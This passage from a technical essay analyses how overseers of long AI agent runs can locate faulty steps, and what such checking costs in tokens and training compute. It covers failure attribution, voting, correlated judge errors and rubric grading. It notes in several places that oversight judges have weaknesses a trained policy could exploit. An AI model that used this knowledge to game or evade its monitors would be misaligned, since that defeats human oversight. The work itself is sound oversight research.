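A single reading by GPT-4o was the best of the three methods at finding the agent, but it was no better than guessing at finding the right step, which a random guess gets 4.16% of the time. Going step by step took five times as many tokens as a single reading and located the error in about two more of the 58 logs. The hybrid located it in about seven logs and used nearly nine times as many tokens as a single reading. That is more than its two parts use combined, presumably because the search runs further into the log when it can stop only at one agent's steps.

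The step-by-step method rereads the earlier record at every step, so its token use should grow much faster than the log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for both parts of the dataset. The all-at-once method used 5,833 tokens on the short logs and 21,581 on the long ones, or 3.7 times as many. The step-by-step method used 6,533 on the short logs and 87,720 on the long ones, or 13.4 times as many, which is close to the square of 3.7. Two points can't establish a growth rate, particularly for a method that stops early, but they are consistent with the formula.

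All three methods got worse as the logs got longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps their accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The step-by-step method declined most steeply. These logs aren't long by current standards. The hand-built system's logs average about 50 steps and roughly 340 tokens per step, so a 130-step log would be about 44,000 tokens, which is shorter than run A.

A single all-at-once reading was better at finding the approximate step. If an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, all at once scores 43.10%, binary search 36.21% and step by step 33.62%. This suggests using one such reading to narrow the search and the rest of the budget to check the region it identifies.

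*Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, attributes the weaknesses of step-by-step checking and binary search to missing context. In step-by-step checking, the model must judge each step before seeing what followed. In a binary search, it loses the earlier context as the segments shrink. A leaf subcall may therefore need both earlier and later text, for instance to learn whether the agent corrected its own mistake.

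Some of the failures in Who&When may be impossible to locate from the logs, which record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of cases. *DoVer* (2025) adds that one session can contain several separate attempts, each with its own error, which makes a single correct label ambiguous. Better prompts alone also raised accuracy noticeably on Who&When, so the original scores understate what GPT-4o could do.

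### What later methods achieve

Sun and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first flags a few suspicious steps, and the second reads the full log with those steps pointed out. Using GPT-4o without the correct answers, this method located 27.78% of errors in the hand-built system's logs, compared with 3.51% for a single reading. In the other logs, it located 33.33%, compared with 13.53% for a single reading.

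However, much of this gain did not come from finding the right region. Flagging steps at random still raised accuracy to 14.81% and 31.75%. Random flags may work on the short logs because these average fewer than nine steps, so three flags cover a good part of each log. On the long logs, five flags cover only about a tenth of the steps, so it seems more likely that the original prompt for the single reading was poor. Choosing steps carefully accounts for the rest of the gain, which is substantial on long logs and almost nothing on short ones.

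Stronger models have since changed the comparison. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic methods with Claude Opus 5 in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows how often each method found the right step when the judge did not know the correct answer.

| Method and model | Algorithm-made systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
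| All at once, GPT-4o | 13.53% | 3.51% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 15.31% | 8.77% |
| All at once, Opus 5 | 46.40% | 22.41% |
| Step by step, Opus 5 | 42.40% | 25.86% |
| Causal graph, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.60% | 29.31% |
| Adaptive influence graph, Opus 5 | 55.20% | 29.31% |

Using a better model improved the results of reading the whole log once far more than any way of splitting the log had improved GPT-4o's search. With Opus 5, going step by step did slightly worse than a single reading on the short logs and slightly better on the long ones, where the difference was two logs out of 58. A gain that small is hardly enough to justify reading the same text several times.

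The two graph methods in the table are more selective about what they read. The causal graph method, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, divides the log into subtasks, describes what success in each would look like, and examines agents and steps only within the subtasks that don't meet their descriptions. It uses 55,085 tokens per log on the hand-built system, about two and a half times as many as a single reading. It can fail if the model infers a dependency between steps that doesn't exist, because the error carries through to the verdict. When Bakish and colleagues ran the released code with Opus 5, it found the right step in 18.97% of the hand-built system's logs, fewer than a single reading by the same model. The graph structure seems not to have helped Opus 5, although it had helped another model.

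In the method of Bakish and colleagues, one agent builds a graph of which steps used the output of which earlier steps. A second agent works backwards through the graph and opens only the parts of the log it selects for checking. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first step opened was also the final answer in 61.3% of cases, but the agent usually checked several steps and relied on the graph alone only 1.6% of the time. The gain was largest for late errors. For failures at the fifth step or later, Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 10.8% with the raw log to 40.5% with this method.

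Selective reading doesn't make the whole check cheaper, because building the graph requires reading the log. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more tokens than reading the raw log once. It would save money if an overseer asked many questions about the same log, since the overseer could build the graph once and reuse it.

Bakish and colleagues used ordinary code to group consecutive steps by the same agent, without removing anything. This much cheaper change gave some models most of the benefit. On the short logs, it raised Sonnet 4 from 20.63% to 48.41% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.84% to 45.24% in a single reading. Opus 5 rose only from 46.40% to 48.80%. An overseer should probably try a clearer layout before making more calls.

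Chen and colleagues found that reading the whole log at once worked clearly better than splitting it up when the logs were complete. Their dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures and records what each agent received as well as what it produced. With the correct answer available, a single reading found the right step in 28.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step and 12.9% for binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts accumulated too much context for the model. An agent that looked up parts of the log as needed reached 30.3%, only slightly more than the single reading.

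The log's contents mattered more than how the judge read them. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the judge's score fell from 28% to 16% with a single reading and from 30% to 17% when it worked as an agent. Removing inputs from the log to save tokens may therefore hurt an overseer more than splitting the check well helps it.

High scores on some newer benchmarks are weak evidence that a leaf can work alone. Researchers inserted the errors in Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs according to *CatchBench* (2026). Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words and never compares it with other steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the first system's runs. The inserted errors evidently leave recognisable traces in the text. Position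 can be just as revealing, since always naming the last step was correct for 96% of one set of retail tasks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

The result reversed on natural errors, meaning those the agents made themselves. On another benchmark (AFTraj), a similar classifier that reads only the current turn found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which saw all the turns so far, found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Part of this difference may come from the type of task, since all the coding failures in the test were inserted and most of the natural failures were in other tasks. The reversal is still a reason to test leaves on natural failures before deciding that they don't need the earlier record.

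### Short solutions with clear steps

Decomposition has done better on mathematical solutions, in which each step builds fairly explicitly on the ones before it. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Node-wise Consistency Verification, which breaks a solution into small claims, called nodes, and asks a model whether each one is correct, given the problem and the earlier claims that passed. The method asks about each claim three times, limits each answer to four tokens, and stops at the first claim that fails.

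They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which the judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of errors that it locates. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were:

| Method | Average F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| One end-to-end check | 45.2 | 177.4 |
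| Eight end-to-end checks with a vote | 49.3 | 1,619.2 |
| Node-wise check | 61.4 | 28.1 |

Another table in the same paper lists an F1 score of 69.0 for the node-wise check, but elsewhere the paper reports that score for a version that uses more compute and reasons about each claim. Even the lower score reported for the node-wise check is clearly better than the score for checking end to end.

The token counts are less impressive than they look, because they appear to include only the tokens that the judge wrote. An average of 28.1 tokens would hardly cover a problem statement, let alone a solution, but it fits a series of very short answers. If each answer takes one to four tokens and each claim needs three answers, the average corresponds to roughly two to nine claims per solution, so the solutions are short too.

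A node-wise check reads the problem and all the earlier claims with each claim, which is the rereading pattern again. Suppose a problem has 100 tokens and its solution has ten claims of 50 tokens each. An end-to-end check reads 600 tokens, while a node-wise check reads 3,750, even if the three answers share one reading of the prompt. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and with the measured numbers of written tokens, the node-wise check costs about 1.9 cents and the end-to-end check about 0.7 cents. With a perfect and free cache, the node-wise check would cost about half as much as the end-to-end check. Neither result is close to the sixfold saving that the written tokens suggest, and without a cache the node-wise check compares even less favorably as solutions get longer.

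The gain in accuracy was also smaller for larger models. With Qwen2.5-72B, the node-wise check scored 63.3, compared with 61.2 for eight end-to-end checks, and with Llama-3.3-70B the two methods tied at 58.0. Part of the gain came from stricter judging. On olympiad problems, the 72-billion-parameter model located 44.8% of errors with the node-wise check and 33.7% with one end-to-end check, but the share of correct solutions it accepted was only 74.3% with the node-wise check, compared with 88.5% with the end-to-end check. In training, such a judge would catch more bad work but also withhold reward from more good work.

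### Leaves that run code

Some errors don't show in the record, however much of it a leaf reads. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, gives examples such as wrong units, or test data that leaked into the training set. Finding these often requires recomputing a number from the agent's code. The evaluation's judge works in the same kind of sandbox as the agent, and reruns calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious and reading can't settle it. The transcripts can exceed 4 million characters, or about a million tokens, so the judge uses search tools instead of reading them in full. It must also cite line numbers, file names or exact values for its claims, so a program can check its report.

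Hu, Shukla and Huang tested whether execution helps in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Their system, AutoTriage, decides whether a failed coding run was the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, such as one with an unreliable test. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning because a policy that loses reward for a defective task learns from noise. They compared three models as judges, each given only the text, the ability to read files as an agent, or a full sandbox in which it could run code and tests.

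GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox agreed best with human labels, with a kappa of 0.833 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Execution did not help every model equally. Weaker judges too often attributed failures to the task and gave plausible defences of the agent. An overseer with this bias would excuse real failures, which is worse in training than random noise because the policy can learn to exploit the bias.

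Replaying part of a run can also test whether a suspected step really caused the failure. Chen and colleagues had a judge propose candidate steps, then restart the system from those points and see what changed. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. FAMAS, which takes more compute, replays the whole task repeatedly and looks for statistical differences between the runs. In a comparison by Wang, Wu and colleagues, FAMAS found the right step in 41.38% of the hand-built system's logs when the correct answer was available, compared with 29.31% for their causal graph. But it used 431,620 tokens per log, nearly eight times as many as the graph and 20 times as many as a single reading.

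A leaf that runs code becomes a small agent run, with a record that it rereads on every turn. If it takes ten turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 55,000 tokens without a cache, which is more than the whole of run A. Giving every leaf in run A such a session would take 5.5 million tokens, over twice as many as having every leaf reread the earlier record. The overseer also needs the files and programs as they were at the step being checked, which requires saving snapshots during the run. Execution is therefore practical mainly for the few claims that remain in doubt after reading.

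## How many extra calls does reliability require?

The counts so far assume that every subcall answers correctly. In practice, leaf calls sometimes return wrong answers, and in a tree with many leaves there are many chances for an error to make the verdict wrong.

A leaf can flag a sound piece, which is a false alarm, or miss a bad one. Suppose the overseer rejects a run whenever any leaf raises a flag, and each leaf flags 1% of sound pieces. If these errors are independent and both runs are sound, run A, with 100 pieces, passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and run B, with 10,000 pieces, almost never passes. For the overseer to reject only one sound run in ten, the leaves would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000 for run A and 1 in 100,000 for run B. A higher rate would be acceptable if false alarms clustered in a few unusual runs.

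Rates this low are hard to measure. The step-checking judge that Mohammadi tested flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. A leaf with a false alarm rate of 3.6% would reject run A 97% of the time even if the run were sound. Showing with 95% confidence that a leaf's false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sound pieces with no false alarms.

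Misses don't accumulate in the same way. If a run contains one bad piece, the verdict depends mostly on the leaf that reads that piece, however many other leaves there are.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The overseer could require more flags before it rejects a run. The table shows how this would affect run A if every leaf is right 99% of the time, whether the piece it checks is sound or bad.

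| Flags needed to reject | Sound runs rejected | Runs with one bad piece rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 26% | 63% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |

With a threshold of two or three flags, the overseer rejects a run with one bad piece only if there are false alarms as well as the real flag. A higher threshold suits failures that show up in several pieces, but it works poorly for finding a single bad step.

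Asking about the same text several times works better, though the rule for combining the answers still matters. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first flaw, so it makes at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad-level solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% (calculated from the reported scores) to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

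Some of that fall may come from bad labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms by hand. Ten pointed to critical errors that the human graders had missed, six pointed to minor errors, and four were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were nonsense.

Majority voting over repeated checks of the whole proof barely changed the results, probably because a checker often misses a subtle flaw in a single reading. If it has a 30% chance of detecting the flaw in each reading and the readings are independent, it will detect the flaw in at least one of nine readings 96% of the time, but in a majority of them only 10% of the time.

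A model can also combine the leaves' reports. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as separate modules with explicit premises and conclusions, and a leaf checks each module. A final call, the calibrator, reads all the error reports and a description of how strict to be, then decides which objections count. This helps because a leaf may flag a typo as readily as a broken argument. In the paper's tests on competition proofs, results were worse without the calibrator.

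### Voting on every step

In his 2016 work on amplification, Paul Christiano noted that combining many decisions by fallible agents can produce a more capable but less reliable system. Each round of amplification therefore needs a second procedure, which he called reliability amplification, to restore reliability. In his simplest proposal, three agents discuss a decision, each suggests an action, and they vote on the suggestions. If each agent fails independently with probability ε, and two good agents can always outvote a bad one, the chance of failure falls from ε to about 3ε², for example from 1% to 0.03%.

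Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked out how much voting a long task needs. Their system, MAKER, gives each step to a separate model call and samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. They call this rule first-to-ahead-by-k. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

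1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time, so its chance of success is this expression to the power s. For a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient k is

k = ⌈ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This k grows in proportion to ln s. The expected number of calls is about s·k/(2p−1), so the total cost grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

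For a leaf that is right 99% of the time and a 90% target for the whole, the formulas give:

| Leaves | Smallest k | Expected calls | Chance that every answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (run A) | 2 | 204 | 99% |
| 10,000 (run B) | 3 | 30,600 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.1 million | 99% |

The results exceed the target because k has to be a whole number. If k were one lower, the chance of success would be about 36% in each row.

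Going from 100 pieces to a million only doubles the number of calls per piece, from about two to about four. The accuracy of the leaf matters much more. Run A needs 204 calls with a leaf that is right 99% of the time, 500 at 90%, and about 8,500 at 60%.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning phase, and set k to 3. They discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning.

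Nearly all steps were settled within the first few votes, but one took 18. Since the winner needed a lead of three, at least eight of those votes must have been wrong. If errors were independent and occurred in around 1 in 1,000 votes, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, a step would essentially never need 18 votes, even in a run of a million steps. In two of the published wrong answers, the model misread the same list, mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, and so proposed the same illegal move.

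An earlier test did not reveal this problem. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. A test of that size can easily miss a problem that affects one step in a million.

### From carrying out steps to judging them

MAKER's task was much easier than an overseer's. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the exact position of the disks, which was enough to determine the one correct answer. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" and lists verification among the next steps. A leaf that judges part of an agent's log may lack information it needs, which voting can't supply.

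The steps were also defined in advance. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which the model proposes ways to split the task and votes on those too. This version multiplied five-digit numbers without error and succeeded on about 95% of six-digit multiplications. That is encouraging, but splitting a multiplication is much simpler than deciding how to divide an agent's log.

Checking is easier in one respect, though, because an overseer usually needs only one verdict, on whether any piece of the run is bad, whereas MAKER needed every answer to be right. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for K yes-or-no items when each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong. If the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to δ takes on the order of K log(K/δ) questions. If later questions can depend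 on earlier answers, on the order of K log(1/δ) is enough, so the number of questions per piece need not grow with the length of the run. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) shows that determining whether at least k pieces are bad takes on the order of K log(k/δ) questions.

The overseer can save calls by asking again only about flagged pieces. Suppose it rejects run B only if the same piece is flagged three times in a row. With independent errors and a leaf that is right 99% of the time, the first round takes 10,000 calls, the second about 100 and the third about one. The overseer would wrongly reject about 1% of sound runs and catch a single bad piece 97% of the time. Voting on every piece would catch more but take three times as many calls.

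In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a rule of this kind to label proofs for training a verifier. They ran several checks on each proof, and when a check reported a problem, further calls voted on whether it was real. A proof got a low score only if enough of the reports giving that score were confirmed. If no report held up, the proof got full marks, and unclear cases were discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. They also found that judging a reported problem is easier than finding one, which strengthens the case for rechecking flags.

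Rechecking flagged pieces doesn't catch misses, because a missed problem has no flag to recheck. If a leaf flags a bad piece only 70% of the time, checking every piece three times and following up any flag would raise this to 97%, provided that the misses are independent and the follow-up confirms every real problem. That takes 300 calls for run A and 30,000 for run B before any follow-up. Reducing misses therefore multiplies the number of calls across the whole tree, whereas rechecking only the flagged pieces can reduce false alarms with few extra calls.

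### Errors that repeat

Voting lowers accuracy when the leaf is wrong more than half the time. If a leaf is right 40% of the time on some kind of piece, first-to-ahead-by-3 voting lowers this to 23%. A leaf that is right 99% of the time overall can still miss one kind of error more than half the time, because most pieces contain no errors.

In Mohammadi's results, for example, one type of injected fault was a promise to the customer that the agent had no basis for making. The judge that checked each step always flagged one of the four invented promises, but flagged the other three only once in 42 attempts. Taking the majority of three samples tripled the calls but caught 16% of these faults, compared with 18% for a single check.

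A broader problem is that different votes can share errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. When the same model voted repeatedly, the correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, where 0 means independent. A majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

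With correlated errors, even an unlimited number of votes leaves some error. In Li and Hai's model, if each judge is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the error of a majority vote can't fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges that are right 99% of the time, this minimum is 0.56% when ρ is 0.84 and 0.13% when ρ is 0.6. If the overseer rejects a run when any piece loses its vote, it would still wrongly reject run A about 43% of the time with the first value and 12.5% with the second. It would reject nearly every sound run B with either. These figures extend the model to more accurate judges than most of those in the study, so they are rough. They do show that s ln s voting depends heavily on independent errors.

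Other measurements also show that a panel of models provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so panels may do better than this on clear-cut errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training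 seed did not remove the shared errors.

Repeated proof checks seem to run into the same limit. Barkallah and colleagues tested their method on 100 research papers with errors that the authors later corrected. Eight runs together missed about 40% of the known errors, even when every flag from any run was counted. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, only 6% would have remained. On a smaller set of proofs reviewed by mathematicians, one run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and further runs raised this only to 71%. If the runs had been independent, two would have found 88%. All runs on this set used the same division into modules, which may partly explain the small gain.

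The contrast with MAKER probably comes from the kind of mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could move a disk correctly and made only occasional errors, so another sample usually corrected them. A judge that can't detect what is wrong with a step will tend to approve it every time. More votes help with occasional errors, but repeated ones call for a different leaf, such as one that is given more of the record or can run the code.

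Christiano's scheme has the same limitation, since it requires the chance of failure to be small on every input, not just on average. This is hard to achieve in training, where the policy can learn to exploit inputs that consistently cause failures.

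## What share of training compute would full checking take?

A developer will weigh the price of a check against the cost of the training it serves. Suppose that generating one episode and training on it takes C operations, and that a full check of the episode takes ρ times as many. If the overseer fully checks a share q of all episodes, checking adds qρC operations per episode on average. The oversight share φ, the fraction of the total that goes to checking, is then

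φ = qρC / (C + qρC) = qρ / (1 + qρ).

If the overseer checks every episode (q = 1), checking takes half of all compute when each check uses as much compute as the episode, and 90% when each check uses nine times as much.

High values of φ are easy to misread, since a rise from 90% to 99% means training takes ten times as much compute. The factor 1 + qρ is often more informative, because it gives total compute as a multiple of what training would take if rewards required none.

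The share of training compute a team can devote to checking depends on its lead over competitors. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* calls a method training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. If checking takes half the compute and the team can't get more hardware, a three-month training run takes six months, so the team needs a lead of more than three months. The overview assesses the finished model's competitiveness separately, and a check that runs only during training doesn't increase the compute needed to use the model afterwards.

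### Christiano's rule

Amplification makes the overseer use more compute than the policy by design, since the overseer calls the model several times per question. In an online discussion, a reader asked Paul Christiano why this wouldn't put the method at a disadvantage against developers whose reward functions take less compute. Christiano replied that the extra compute is acceptable only if the overseer runs rarely enough. If each run takes ten times as much compute as a run of the policy, the overseer must run less than a tenth as often.

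The rule's limit on φ depends on what the factor of ten covers. If the overseer uses ten times as much compute as generating an episode and training on it, the rule keeps qρ below 1 and φ below 50%. If it uses ten times as much as generation alone, it takes 20N operations per token, compared with 8N for generation and the update together, so ρ is 2.5 and checking a tenth of the episodes takes 20% of the compute. On either reading the rule gives an upper limit, and a developer under pressure would probably want to stay well below 50%.

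Christiano also remarked that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. A tenfold slowdown corresponds to a φ of 90%, so this view could justify a very large budget for checking. The overview similarly notes that reinforcement learning may be much more expensive than plain language modelling, but that the comparison is irrelevant if language modelling alone can't produce powerful systems.

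The reader doubted whether a policy rewarded on only some episodes would learn well enough to compete, which can't be determined from the formula. The reader also questioned whether the scheme needs reinforcement learning at all. The reader said developers use it when they have no demonstrations, when evaluating takes less work than demonstrating, or when they want the model to surpass its demonstrators. If the amplified overseer can already do the task as well as the developer wants, the model could imitate it instead.

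This objection is somewhat persuasive against amplification, but less so against checking long trajectories. An overseer that can find the faulty step in a 50,000-token programming run may not be able to write the program itself, so it may be unable to provide a demonstration.

The reader's last doubt was that training with an elaborate overseer might produce a weaker policy than training on a simple reward. A policy trained on a simple reward may learn to predict that reward and search for actions that score well. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the policy, predicting it takes up more of the policy's capacity, so the policy can consider fewer actions. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, φ understates the drawbacks of an elaborate overseer, because it counts compute and not the quality of the resulting policy.

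### The budget for run A

Suppose the overseer and the policy each have N active parameters. Generation takes 2N operations per token and the update takes 6N, so run A's 50,000 tokens take 400,000N operations.

The tree for run A has 125 subcalls. Assume that each one reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000. A leaf reads its 500-token piece and about 1,500 tokens of instructions and earlier context. A parent reads its instructions and its children's conclusions, without the reasoning behind them. The check then costs

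125 × (2,000 + 1,000) × 2N = 750,000N.

Dividing by 400,000N gives a ρ of about 1.9, so checking every episode takes 65% of the total compute. The total is 2.9 times what training would use if computing rewards took no compute, so a run that would otherwise take three months would take almost nine on the same hardware.

If the same model instead checks the run end to end, reading it once and writing 1,000 tokens, ρ is 0.26 and φ is 20%. The tree takes about seven times as much compute, mainly because the piece being checked makes up only a sixth of the tokens that a leaf processes. The rest is instructions, context and the leaf's own reasoning. The tree's φ would rise to 79% if each subcall wrote 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000, and would still be 56% if each wrote almost nothing.

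With three votes per subcall, ρ is 5.6 and φ, checking's share of training compute, is 85%. If each of the 100 leaves instead rereads everything before its piece without a cache, the leaves read about 2.5 million tokens in total. In that case, if each leaf writes 1,000 tokens and there are no parent calls, ρ is 13 and φ is 93%.

Checking an episode with the basic tree costs about $4.40 at Claude Opus 4.8 prices, or $4.4 million for a million episodes. Written tokens make up a third of the tokens but 71% of the cost. A developer that runs its own model would pay less.

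### The effect of length

The share doesn't rise with length as long as each leaf reads a bounded amount. Let the overseer have M active parameters, and let each subcall read r tokens, write w tokens and take v votes. With pieces of c tokens and b children per parent, the cost ratio is

ρ = v · (M/N) · (r + w)/(4c) · b/(b−1).

The length of the run, T, cancels out of the ratio. A run that is 100 times as long needs 100 times as many subcalls, but it also takes 100 times as much compute to generate and train on. For run B, 12,501 subcalls use 75 million N of compute and training uses 40 million N, so the ratio is again 1.9.

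The table applies the same assumptions to more demanding checks. The fourth row uses MAKER's voting rule with a 90% target for the whole tree and subcalls that are right 99% of the time. In the last row, each comparison of two pieces reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000.

| Check | Run A: ρ | Run A: φ | Run B: ρ | Run B: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, one vote | 1.9 | 65% | 1.9 | 65% |
| Tree, three votes | 5.6 | 85% | 5.6 | 85% |
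| Every leaf runs code for ten turns | 27.5 | 96% | 27.5 | 96% |
| Tree, enough votes for the target | 3.8 | 79% | 5.7 | 85% |
| Every leaf rereads the earlier record | 13 | 93% | 1,251 | 99.9% |
| Every pair of pieces | 74 | 98.7% | 7,499 | 99.99% |

The share rises with length only in the last three rows. The increase is small for voting, but rereading and pairwise comparison take a lot of compute for run A and are infeasible for run B, where rereading would multiply training compute by about 1,250 even if the record fitted into a context window.

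The code row shows that a check can take a great deal of compute for reasons unrelated to the run's length. An overseer that gives every leaf a sandbox uses almost 15 times as much compute as one that uses the basic tree, whether the run is short or long.

### What the budget leaves out

The largest omission is attention. By the earlier estimate for a model of width 8,192, attention adds about 51% to the compute for generating and training on run A, but only 3% to the compute for a 3,000-token subcall. Including it lowers ρ to 1.3 and φ to 56%. Splitting the run therefore saves the overseer attention compute that the simple rule doesn't count, because each leaf has a much shorter context than the policy.

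If the policy in run B attended to all 5 million tokens, its compute would rise about fiftyfold and φ would fall below 4%. A policy with a one-million-token window can't do this. It would have to summarise or drop old parts of its record, and it might use a form of attention that needs less compute. For realistic long runs, φ should lie between 4% and 65%, depending on how the policy manages its context.

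The sum treats every token in the record as one that the policy wrote, although some are tool outputs. This makes little difference to the count of operations, because the policy has to read tool outputs and the update usually has to process them, even though the update doesn't train the policy to produce them. The sum also leaves out the compute that the tools use, for example to run a test suite, and including it would lower ρ.

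The calculation also assumes that the policy keeps a cache between turns. Suppose run A has 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each and the policy has no cache. The policy would then process about 1.3 million tokens during generation, and φ would drop to 21%. The check would take as much compute as before, and φ would drop only because generation took more.

Checking compute scales in direct proportion to the overseer's size. For the basic tree, φ would be 16% if the overseer had a tenth of the policy's active parameters and 88% if it had four times as many. A frozen reference copy of the policy raises training compute from 8N to 10N per token, which lowers φ from 65% to 60%.

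Finally, the formula covers only reinforcement learning. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has no episodes that need checking. If pretraining took four times as much compute as reinforcement learning, excluding checks, the basic tree would take 27% of the combined total. That figure gets closer to 65% as a developer spends a larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning.

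### Measured shares in rubric grading

Of the methods researchers have timed during training, rubric grading is the most similar to a decomposed check. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each of several criteria, and the points for these criteria add up to the reward. The judge usually runs once per criterion and reads the whole answer each time, so rubric grading splits up the question but not the text being checked.

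Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their method, RuscaRL, uses the criteria for grading and also shows some of them to the policy during training. At each step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. A 32-billion-parameter grader judged these 512 responses against 11.5 criteria on average, which took 5,888 calls. Grading took about 60 seconds of a 115-second step, while writing the responses took 40 seconds and the update 15.

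Zhou and colleagues describe rubric rewards as roughly doubling the cost of training. That is correct for time, since each step took 115 seconds instead of 55. But the grader ran on a second machine, so each step took up about four times as much machine time, unless other work filled the machines' idle time.

The share was even higher in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiments, computing rewards took 70% to 80% of each step, even though the judge had as many GPUs as the training. Each step had 32 prompts, with four responses and about 11 criteria per prompt, so the judge made only about 1,400 decisions. However, it reasoned before each one and, like the policy, had 32 billion parameters.

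At the low end, *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward stage that took only 7% of the training step's time. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the responses of a 14-billion-parameter policy. Writing the responses took 71% and the update 22%.

The next table compares these times with a rough count of operations. The count assumes that every judge call reads the response once without a cache, and it leaves out instructions, prompts and the judge's output. It assumes one call per response for Gao and colleagues and includes the reference copy for Zhou and colleagues.

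| Experiment | Judge and policy size | Calls per response | Measured share of time | Calculated share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7B and 14B | 1 | 7% | 11% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 32B and 7B | 11.5 | 52% | 91% |
| Ye and colleagues | 32B and 32B | 11 | 70–80% | 73% |

One judge took much less time than the other two because the judges differed in size and number of calls. Time is otherwise a poor measure of compute. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the grader took about half the time but, by this count, nine tenths of the operations. This is probably partly because the grader mostly read, while the policy wrote its responses, and writing takes longer per token. A prefix cache could also have removed much of the repeated reading, since the grader's prompt puts the conversation before the criterion. The judge used by Ye and colleagues had to write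 out its reasoning, which is slow.

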